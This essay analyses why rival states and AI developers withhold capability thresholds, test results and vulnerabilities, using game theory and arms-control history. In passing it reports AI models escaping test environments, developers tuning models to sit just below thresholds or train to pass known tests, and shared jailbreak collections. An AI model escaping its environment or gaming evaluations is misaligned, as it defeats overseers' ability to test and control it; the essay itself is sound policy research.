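# Why rival states and AI companies withhold risk thresholds and vulnerabilities, and when they have shared such information

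## What would states and AI companies have to tell each other?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and some of the models can already do work that an attacker would pay for, such as finding security flaws in widely used software. Several developers have responded by publishing capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to act, for example by adding safeguards or holding back a release. Pre-coordination means that governments and companies agree with each other, before any crisis, where the thresholds lie, what they will disclose when a model crosses one, and how each of them will respond.

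Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can break into hospital networks without human help, which puts it over the company's own risk threshold. At first, only the company knows. Its government will want to know the same day. Competing companies also have an interest, since their next models may well have the same ability, as do allied governments whose hospitals run the same software and rival governments whose hospitals quite possibly run it too. Somebody has to decide whom to tell, when, and whether to share only the fact that a model has crossed the threshold, the test report, or the list of flaws that the model exploited. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how, if nobody has settled this beforehand, the parties hold the critical conversations for the first time in the middle of the crisis, or without knowing how the others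 reason.

Economists call it asymmetric information when one party knows something relevant that another does not, and in AI the gap is wide. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported on such incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers. In these incidents, models did things that an independent evaluator would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment. Many had not become public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Most had caused no known harm in the real world, but a foreign ministry could not have learned from public sources how often they happened.

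### Five kinds of information

What the parties might tell each other ranges from a telephone number to a working attack.

Procedures and contact points are the least sensitive information to share, because a recipient can do little damage with them. They establish whom to contact in the other government or company, who may speak with authority, and what the parties count as an incident. In November 2026 The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why this matters: if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An investor in the same article asked whether the text of the AI incident channel that the two countries had agreed to set up would define an "incident" at all (a stolen model, an intrusion, a market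 crash?) and who would staff each end. A hostile government could use the channel to send false reassurance during a real attack, but that risk is more a reason to agree on ways of checking messages than to go without a channel.

Threshold definitions state what a model must be able to do before someone acts. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) borrows wording for its proposal from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. One test is whether a model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that knows a competitor's definition can test its own model against it and stop at the same point. Mengesha sees a further benefit in sharing thresholds, citing experiments on climate cooperation that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2014. Players in such games pay into a common fund, and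 everyone loses heavily if the total stays below a threshold. When the players do not know where the threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. The analogy with AI is loose, because the players were unsure where the catastrophe lay, and a company's published threshold shows how the company says it will behave but is only its guess at where catastrophe lies.

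A competitor can use the same definition to learn how far it can go before others react, and a developer can use it to tune a model to score just below the threshold. The US government finalised a framework for testing frontier models by early August 2026 but was still keeping it confidential in September, so outsiders could not tell what standards it asked companies to meet, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's opinion piece *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* justified the secrecy by arguing that early testing gives the government a head start on new means of cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. It also conceded that nobody approves medicines or cars through secret tests, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence in the tester.

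An incident notice tells another government or company that something has gone wrong. A recipient that hears within hours can disconnect the affected systems, look for the same AI agent elsewhere, and avoid retaliating for an attack that nobody ordered. But the sender admits a failure and reveals where its systems are currently weak, which customers, courts and enemies can use against it. With incidents in the tens of thousands, a duty to report every one would swamp any recipient. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading developers, warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that serious ones get lost, and that short deadlines yield unreliable reports if they require a finished analysis of causes.

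Test results show what a model did. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) describes a case in which a government made good use of them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within six days the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its own results, which showed that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. Two days later, the British government wrote to business leaders about the heightened risk and how to respond.

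A rival reading such results learns roughly how far ahead the developer is, which abilities are now within reach, and whose servers are worth breaking into. Governments also have defensive reasons to want this knowledge. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, advises them to track progress abroad so they can detect when rivals approach dangerous thresholds. It also warns that a benchmark score is hard to translate into a level of risk. The British institute, for example, could not say with certainty from its results whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

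The test methods themselves and the vulnerabilities that testing finds are at the top of the scale. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, and security specialists call it a zero-day until the program's maker learns of it. A model vulnerability is a flaw in an AI model or its safeguards that lets someone misuse the model or lets it behave against instructions. A jailbreak, for instance, is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues point out in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that some flaws affect many AI systems at once, so a warning from one developer can protect the users of all the others. But a description that lets an engineer fix a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it until it is fixed. Sharing test methods carries a different risk, because a developer that has the questions in advance can train a model to pass without making it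 any safer.

Information like this is dual-use. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that some people use the term to mean "both civilian and military" and others "both beneficial and harmful". A zero-day in hospital software fits both definitions. The ranking by sensitivity is only rough, because an incident notice that names an unrepaired flaw can do more damage than a page of test scores, and a vulnerability loses most of its danger once every hospital has installed the fix.

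A state or company that receives information still has to decide whether to believe it. Mengesha uses the economists' term "cheap talk" for announcing commitments at no cost and with little prospect of honouring them. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act that others believe because a party with different intentions would find it too expensive. For example, a company could deposit a bond that it forfeits if it fails to act once a model crosses the declared threshold. The bond costs little if the company means to keep its word, but if it means to press on regardless, posting the bond pays only when the gain from pressing on, plus the benefit of seeming trustworthy, exceeds the bond multiplied by the chance that someone detects the breach. Mengesha suggests such bonds as part of a registry in which companies and governments would file their response plans in advance. But if nobody outside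 the company sees the test results, the chance of detection is close to zero, and even a large bond is no evidence that the company will keep its word.

### Four routes

In the hospital example, the news could reach other companies, the company's own government, an ally and a rival. The terms of sharing differ for each.

The main arrangement among companies is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with no Chinese developer among them. They may exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to break into their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but they may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*,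 says that members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. This is the association's account of its own work, but it does show that direct competitors will share sensitive material under some conditions.

Information sharing is poor outside the agreement. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Eight coordinate with other organisations to some degree, but recipients do not pass reports on by default, and a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to notify each company separately. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks better sharing second in importance and describes developers as now learning lessons in isolation.

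In the United States, AI companies share such information with their government largely by choice. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, according to the text reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). An executive order that year required companies to report, but that requirement ended with the order. The order's successor, issued in June 2026, asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* stresses that this is voluntary. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or disclose whether a company took part. The companies' own promises also leave them discretion. Google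 DeepMind says it "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, wording that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls fairly vague.

This route can also discourage companies from sharing information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum argues that if taking part in an industry forum exposes a member to a legal duty to report, the member will rationally say less there. That incentive is real, although the Forum's members also have an interest in narrow reporting duties.

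US allies have had uneven access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic gave access to 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. In May, Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* noted that three Japanese banks had reportedly received access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister.

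Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency late that month. During the months of negotiation that followed, the White House restricted foreign access and later eased the limits. By September the agency was testing Mythos 5 but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). An unnamed source said the British institute had not received the newer version either. Two weeks later Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would get no access to further models from either company. In this case, then, a private company was dealing with foreign agencies while its home government controlled their access, rather than allied governments sharing with each other.

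A government can warn a rival about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident itself. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before Washington and Beijing could agree on a threshold for notifying each other, each would need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents.

### Mengesha's case for starting locally

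Mengesha concludes that global coordination, by which he means shared threat models, uniform standards and binding enforcement, is unrealistic under present conditions. He argues that strategic rivalry makes states less willing to share assessments, thresholds or vulnerabilities across borders. Competition gives both states and firms reasons to conceal strategically important capabilities, and promises made in advance lose credibility when the other side may be hiding the very capability at issue. Sensitive technical information is also dual-use, so a workable scheme would have to restrict who sees it or delay its release.

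He would begin with smaller groups, such as a single country, a pair of friendly states like the United States and Britain, a consortium of developers, or one industry. These groups would keep their procedures compatible so they could join up later. He argues that partial schemes matter even without the major rivals, because durable regimes often start locally and spread as trust accumulates, and because even a few willing participants gain from knowing how the others will respond.

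The argument is plausible, but the four works Mengesha cites for it do not examine what AI developers or governments have done with information about AI. For the unwillingness to share, he cites Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), a general work. For the incentive to conceal, he cites a 2017 article by Lieber and Press on nuclear counterforce, meaning strikes against an opponent's nuclear weapons. For the point about dual-use information, he cites two National Research Council reports, one from 2004 on biotechnology and one from 2007 on science and security after the attacks of September 2001.

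The AI record also gives some reason to doubt Mengesha's general claim, which groups assessments, thresholds and vulnerabilities together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds that any foreign competitor can read. Starting locally may not be easy either, since close allies had trouble getting access to Mythos. The claim needs testing separately for each kind of information, against what rivals have actually exchanged. "Unrealistic" is too strong for at least part of the list if rivals have shared measurements or accident reports in other dangerous fields. But Mengesha may be too optimistic about how far trust spreads from a local start if even the telephone lines rivals agreed to set up have gone unanswered in a crisis.

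## Why do rivals hide information when both would gain from sharing it?

Political scientists have studied this question in the context of war. War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee the outcome would do better to agree to it without fighting. They could foresee it, at least roughly, if they shared what each knows about its own forces, plans and determination, because rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what prevents them from sharing this information.

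He argues that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misstate it, because it wants a good deal as well as peace. A government that appears stronger or more determined than it is may deter a challenge or win a concession. A strong government may hide its strength if disclosure would leave it vulnerable or spoil its chance of a successful first strike. It may also hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

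Fearon uses a small model to show why talking does not solve the problem. State A is about to seize some territory, and state B will then either accept the loss or go to war. A does not know how bad a war would be for B. Before A moves, B can announce what it considers worth fighting for, and it loses nothing by doing so. If A took less whenever B sounded determined, B would sound determined even if it would never fight. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement and takes what it would have taken anyway. A government announcing that its country's AI models are far below any dangerous threshold is in B's position, since a careless government would announce the same thing.

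On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but such warnings had little effect in Berlin. The German foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Berlin backed Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had already become difficult.

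Fearon is more tentative about hidden strength, which is closer to the AI case. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Fearon thinks concealment plausibly explains some such disagreements, but he says nobody had worked out the theory.

His second explanation for war is the commitment problem. Even if a state is completely open about the present, it may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep a bargain once it could gain by breaking it. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. It treats the commitment problem as the larger danger and, if it is right, two governments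 might still fear each other after sharing everything they know.

### How much trust does sharing take?

A government that discounts everything its rival says still has to decide whether to share information itself. Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* treats this decision as a question of trust. According to Wheeler (2008), Kydd defines trust as a belief that the other side would rather cooperate than take advantage of one's own cooperation. Kydd treats this belief as a probability, so one can calculate how much trust a government needs before sharing information.

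Suppose two governments have each found ways around the safeguards of their own country's AI models, and many of these methods also work on the other country's models. Each government can share its methods or keep them secret. The payoffs for one government might look like this, using illustrative numbers:

| | The rival shares | The rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The government shares | R = 4 | S = −2 |
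| The government withholds | T = 3 | P = 1 |

If both sides share their lists of vulnerabilities, both can repair their models. If the government takes the rival's list and gives nothing, it can repair its own models, but the rival's stay vulnerable and an accident there could spread. The worst result for the government is to share its list and get nothing back, because the rival then has a set of working attacks.

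Call p the chance that the rival shares too. On average, sharing brings pR + (1 − p)S and withholding brings pT + (1 − p)P. Sharing pays when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

Here P − S, what the government loses by sharing with a rival that withholds, is 3. R − T, what it gains by sharing with a rival that shares, is 1. The threshold is therefore 3/4, so the government should share only if it thinks the rival is at least 75% likely to do the same. With less sensitive information, such as a description of the flaws without the working attacks, S might be −0.5, which would reduce the potential loss to 1.5 and the threshold to 60%. A bigger common benefit also lowers the threshold, to 50% if S stays at −2 but R rises to 6.

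The formula applies only if a government gains more when both sides share (R) than when it takes the rival's list and gives nothing (T). A government that prefers the second outcome will never share in a single exchange, even if it is sure the rival will.

The rival is also less likely to share than to be trustworthy, because even a trustworthy rival may withhold. Suppose each government is trustworthy and thinks there is a 70% chance that the other is. Since 70% is below the required 75%, each withholds, and they end up with P although both wanted R. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which states with no hostile intentions come into conflict because they wrongly distrust each other.

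Wheeler finds Kydd's account of trust inadequate. He draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who held that trust requires people who will forgo their own advantage, which a pure egoist never does. The trust Kydd describes lasts only as long as the payoffs that support it. If one country's lead in AI grew until it would gain more from exploiting the other's cooperation (T) than from mutual cooperation (R), its past cooperation would be a poor guide to its next move.

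### What to hide and what to show

The size of S depends largely on what the rival can do with the information. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses military capabilities that, unlike a new tank, may stop working once an enemy understands them. In the 1960s, the United States kept secret that it was tracking Soviet missile submarines, for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. They did so after a spy ring gave the secret away, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the capability.

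Secrecy also has a drawback, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. If a government only claims to have the weapon, the enemy may not believe it, and if the government demonstrates the weapon, the enemy may learn how to defend itself. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that in long peacetime rivalries the choice depends on whether the state has another way of doing the same thing and how easily the adversary could respond. Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet command systems, was hard to replace and the Soviets could have blocked it fairly easily, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence. That ability was hardly unique, and the Soviets would have found it slow and expensive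 to change their procedures.

Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, while feeding the Soviets false technical details. The deception seems to have worked, but it also gives rivals a reason to doubt demonstrations.

Mengesha cites Lieber and Press for the incentive to conceal capabilities, although their article *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) mainly argues that concealment is getting harder. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening and hiding them, and more accurate weapons and better remote sensing are undermining both. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), object that the article gives no valid technical basis for this claim as it applies to American missile submarines. But where Lieber and Press are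 right, a state that relies on hiding has more reason to guard its remaining secrets, since each one it reveals narrows the search for its weapons.

A government may exaggerate its lead in AI to deter a rival or to get better terms from it. It may also want the rival to react, because revealing a capability can lead a rival to waste resources, as an article in War on the Rocks argues, citing the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. But a government also has reason to hide a lead, because a rival that believes in it might start a crash programme, try sabotage or, in the worst case, attack before the lead becomes decisive.

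Green and Long's two questions suggest what such a government would publish. A high test score is fairly safe to publish, because a rival cannot cancel the ability by reading about it. A zero-day is worth hiding, because a rival that learns of it can make it useless with one software update. AI training methods are also worth hiding, because a rival that learns how a company trained its model may be able to build the same thing. A rival is therefore likely to see scores without the methods or flaws behind them, and it cannot work out the size of the lead from what the other side claims or leaves out.

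### Small steps, and how to fake them

Even proposing an exchange can look like weakness. Weisiger (2024) observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government that seems too eager for arms control may face demands for political concessions in return. Later, the two sides would also have to work out how to prove compliance without helping each other's spies.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other through costly signals if they are willing to take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy players are. For example, rivals could start with a modest exchange and move to bigger ones if it goes well. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present Kydd's model as a two-round game. Both players decide whether to cooperate, see what the other did, and decide again. The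 stakes in the first round can be smaller or larger than in the second.

A hostile player can cooperate in the first round to win the other player's trust, then exploit it in the second. In Yoder and Haynes's example, if both rounds have the same stakes, a hostile player gives up 1 point by cooperating in the first, whatever the other player does. It may then get to exploit a trusting partner in the second round, for 2 points instead of nothing. If there is a one in three chance that the partner is trustworthy, the deception yields an average of two-thirds of a point in that round. A hostile player will therefore fake cooperation if the first-round stakes are less than two-thirds of the second-round stakes.

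A trustworthy player loses only a third of a point on average by cooperating at full stakes, because it gains when its partner is trustworthy too. It stands to gain the same two-thirds of a point later, so it will take the risk until the first-round stakes are twice those of the second. When the first-round stakes are between two-thirds and two times those of the second, only trustworthy players cooperate in the first round, so cooperating proves their intentions.

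Kydd concludes that such a range exists however deep the mistrust. But the range narrows as mistrust grows. If the chance that the partner is trustworthy is one in ten, the same arithmetic limits the first step to between 20% and 25% of the value of what is to follow. Two governments that value a disclosure differently could easily miss that range. A list of contact points probably gives away too little to show that the sender is trustworthy, since a deceiver would share it too, and a set of unrepaired flaws may be too dangerous for an honest government to send first.

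Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Each player randomly received either trustworthy or hostile payoffs and knew the odds that the other player had each type. As Kydd predicted, cooperation was a stronger sign of trustworthiness when the first-round stakes were higher. Fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated were trustworthy when the first-round stakes were a fifth of the second-round stakes, compared with nearly 85% when they were double. Pairs of trustworthy players did best when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

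The students still did much worse than the theory predicts. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was one in three, 60 to 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. The behavior of students playing for a dollar is weak evidence of how foreign ministries behave. But the students knew the exact payoffs and odds, which no government does, so it would be surprising if governments found the right first step more easily.

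### Could two rivals agree to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a game of this kind to study a moratorium on superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They want to answer the common objection that pausing can never be in a state's interest, because its rival would carry on and win.

In the model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. Racing improves a state's chance of reaching superintelligence first, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, a catastrophe for both states. The result depends on how far ahead the leading state is, how much better winning is than losing, how uncertain the path to superintelligence is, and how bad the catastrophe would be. C is the harm of the catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, so C = 3 means the catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

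One analysis identifies four possible "worlds" for two states deciding whether to pause or race in AI development. In Safe Harmony, both pause because a catastrophe would be so damaging. In Preemption, both race because each fears the rival's victory more than the catastrophe. In Subversion, the leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Trust, each state would pause if it were sure the other would, but would race if it expected the other to race, so mistrust is the only obstacle to a pause.

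In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, at the lowest uncertainty plotted in the paper, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. By the paper's formulas, the Trust world then covers values of C from about 1.6 to 8.9. Below that range a state races even if it is certain that its rival will pause, and above it a state pauses even if it is certain that its rival will race.

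Within the range, the trust threshold worked out above applies, with pausing in place of sharing. At C = 2, a state has to be about 79% sure that its rival will pause, compared with 48% at C = 3 and 20% at C = 5. Two governments that both expect a very bad catastrophe therefore need much less trust to pause. Under the formulas, the Trust world also exists only in close races. With the same settings, it disappears once the leader's chance of winning, if both states make the same choice, passes about 79%, and trust no longer decides the outcome.

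The model probably understates what states would lose by pausing. It assumes that when both pause, one of them still wins the full prize, only safely, so neither loses anything from the delay. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of researchers. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. The authors argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, but part of their evidence is the 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

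A more serious gap is that both states in the model know the size of the lead and how bad a catastrophe would be. The model includes uncertainty about what the rival will do, but not the concealment that Fearon describes. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a pause would be stable in more cases if states were less sure who was ahead. This is in line with earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. If the conjecture is right, two governments would gain by telling each other how dangerous their AI models are, but could make the race worse by revealing exactly how far each has got. It would be hard to share the first without the second, because a test result often reveals both.

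## When does proving compliance endanger the state that provides the proof?

Arms control has the same problem. A government that has promised not to build a weapon can prove it by letting the other side inspect its sites, but the inspectors will also see things unrelated to the promise, such as how thinly a base is guarded. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

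Information that proves a state's compliance can also help a rival gain an advantage over it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and use it to explain why states refuse inspectors. It is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, since the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by giving the other side enough access to its territory. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch cheating at once, so neither government would have to trust the other.

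### How much detection does a deal need?

In the model, two states repeatedly divide something they both want. One state, the builder, could arm itself to get a larger share. The other, the monitor, tries to find out whether the builder is arming.

In each period the monitor either takes a costly step, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers the builder a share. The builder decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can then secretly spend money on arming. If the attempt succeeds, everyone knows immediately and the builder can demand more. If it fails, the monitor may still discover the attempt.

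Without a deal, the builder arms, and both states are worse off than they could be because someone has to pay for the weapons or for the response to them. Under a deal, the monitor offers the builder a better share and the builder stops arming. If the monitor catches the builder cheating, it withdraws the better share.

Some deals involve no inspections, and the monitor relies on unilateral monitoring, meaning satellites, spies and other means of its own. Such a deal is possible only if

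d[L + t(1 − L)]S ≥ −k + dL(W − V)

The right-hand side is the builder's temptation to cheat. Arming costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability L. Success gives the builder W, compared with the V it would get if caught and punished. The left-hand side is what the builder risks. S is the surplus the two states save by having a deal, and is the most the monitor can offer the builder. The builder loses this reward if the arming succeeds, because success is visible, or if it fails and the monitor detects the attempt, which has probability t. The discount factor d is a little below 1 because later payoffs count for less.

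The article gives no numbers, so the values here are illustrative: d = 0.95, S = 2, k = 0.2 and W − V = 8. If arming has a 10% chance of success per period, the temptation is 0.56, and the monitor must detect at least 22% of failed attempts to outweigh it. If the chance is 20%, the temptation rises to 1.32 and the required detection rate to 62%. These results hold the other values fixed, although in the full model S and V could also change as arming became easier.

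With these numbers, once the chance of success passes about 28%, even certain detection is not enough. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that each period is short enough for the monitor to respond before much arming has happened, which is more realistic for battleships than for software.

How much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on its terms. A treaty that lets a technically advanced state keep a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows none, because a few secret weapons change the balance of power much more if the other side believes the state has none.

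### How much openness is too much?

If the monitor's own intelligence is not good enough, the builder can raise the detection rate by admitting inspectors. In the model, this always makes a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, as long as the inspectors learn nothing militarily useful beyond whether the builder is arming.

Inspectors usually do learn more, and what they learn would help the monitor in a war or an arms race. If it helps enough, the monitor does better by using it against the builder than by keeping to the deal. The builder can also shut out the inspectors and arm openly. A deal must leave both states at least as well off as these alternatives would, which limits how much the builder can reveal.

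With the same illustrative numbers, the monitor's payoff from turning on an inspected builder can exceed its payoff without any deal by at most about 1.4 when arming has a 10% chance of success, and by at most about 0.6 when the chance is 20%. Easier arming therefore makes a deal harder, because the monitor needs to see more while the builder can safely show less.

Suppose that satellites and spies alone would detect 30% of attempts. At a 10% chance of success, that is enough without inspections. At 20%, inspections must add at least 32 percentage points, raising detection to 62%. If every ten points of extra detection also give the monitor a military advantage worth 0.1, the builder can safely allow detection of up to about 91%, and a deal is possible. But if every ten points give the monitor an advantage worth 0.3, the builder can safely allow only about 50%. Any inspection thorough enough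 to convince the monitor would then be too dangerous for the builder, so no deal is possible.

How quickly the danger grows depends on what inspectors must examine and what else is at those sites. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production happens slowly in a few large plants, whereas weapons work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspectors would therefore need access to many military bases to verify the second ban.

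In 1951, the CIA explicitly weighed whether the United States or the Soviet Union would learn more from mutual inspections, in an estimate that Coe and Vaynman found and reproduce in part in their online appendix. The CIA expected the Soviets to "gain heavily" in atomic research, about which they had little intelligence, and the Americans to pick up more general information, because Soviet society was so closed. It recommended limits on inspections even though it thought only unrestricted ones would bring full Soviet disclosure.

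Some of the danger is avoidable, since an inspector who has come to count missiles need not see the radar next door. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that sometimes the proof itself is dangerous. To show that its bases hold no banned weapons, a state has to disclose where the bases are, which gives the other side a list of targets.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the Gulf War, the United States imposed sanctions on Iraq, carried out limited strikes and invaded in 2003, largely to end Iraq's pursuit of weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman ask why the two governments did not agree on disarmament with inspections, which would have left both better off.

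American intelligence could not have established from outside whether Iraq was complying. Iraq had hidden the progress of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. It also still had the people it needed to start again. In the model's terms, L was high and t was low.

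Inspectors could have found out more, but the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown. Coe and Vaynman draw here on a 2018 article by Gregory Koblentz. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Iraq obstructed visits almost exclusively at sites of this kind, and on captured tapes Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

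A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether Iraq was complying could in principle have avoided this danger. But Iraq had little reason to believe an inspectorate would be neutral, because the United States had reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the UN's inspection body.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide. This mistake cannot occur in the model, because both states know exactly how dangerous openness is for the builder. A real government that protects its secrets may lose the deal and also look guilty.

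The evidence on Saddam's motives is strong. Koblentz also found nothing to support the common view that Saddam deliberately left doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. They argue that sufficiently thorough inspections were feasible because the Iraq Survey Group carried them out at modest cost after the invasion. But the group worked in an occupied country whose regime had already fallen. If the United States wanted Saddam gone, it might also have kept up its pressure on him whatever the inspectors reported.

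### Battleships and bombers

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their large warships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties held back competition in big ships until the mid-1930s without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but these hardly mattered.

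An aircraft factory, by contrast, could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Inspections could have dealt with both problems. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both the British and the French thought this had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any new agreement on land or air forces.

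Britain refused inspections because some of its stocks of war material had fallen to a level that the Admiralty called dangerous and considered acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman quote internal documents from the time, which are better evidence of these motives than public speeches, where a government may give any reason it likes.

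Britain was partly worried about what inspections would reveal to France, a friendly state. It had guaranteed French security in the Treaty of Locarno, and ministers thought inspections would show France how little the guarantee was worth. This goes somewhat beyond the model, in which the danger comes from a rival that exploits what it has seen.

Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference transcripts and internal discussions for the idea that the powers limited only offensive weapons. The negotiators never agreed on which weapons were offensive, since each state described the weapons it depended on most as defensive.

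Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They therefore tested the theory on important cases, but the figure does not show that the trade-off caused this spending or that better inspections would have prevented it. They claim only that a severe trade-off arose some of the time in each setting. They also chose the settings for variety rather than at random, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how often the problem stopped agreements elsewhere.

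### Politics at home and the wish to stay ahead

Coe and Vaynman argue that harmless inspections would have settled the domestic disputes that many scholars blame for the failures of arms control. In Washington, for example, hawks found the monitoring in proposed treaties too weak, while doves were ready to accept it. In their account, the two camps disagreed about how likely Soviet cheating was and how much damage it would do. If inspections had been harmless, both governments could have adopted whatever level of monitoring the most suspicious hawk demanded.

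This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the hawks were sincere, but the paper's appendix contains evidence that arguments about inspection were sometimes a pretext. The United States occasionally proposed inspections that it would not have accepted on its own territory, expecting the Soviets to refuse and look bad. Before the INF Treaty of 1987, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Officials can call a merely embarrassing fact a military secret, and foreigners will find it hard to tell the difference.

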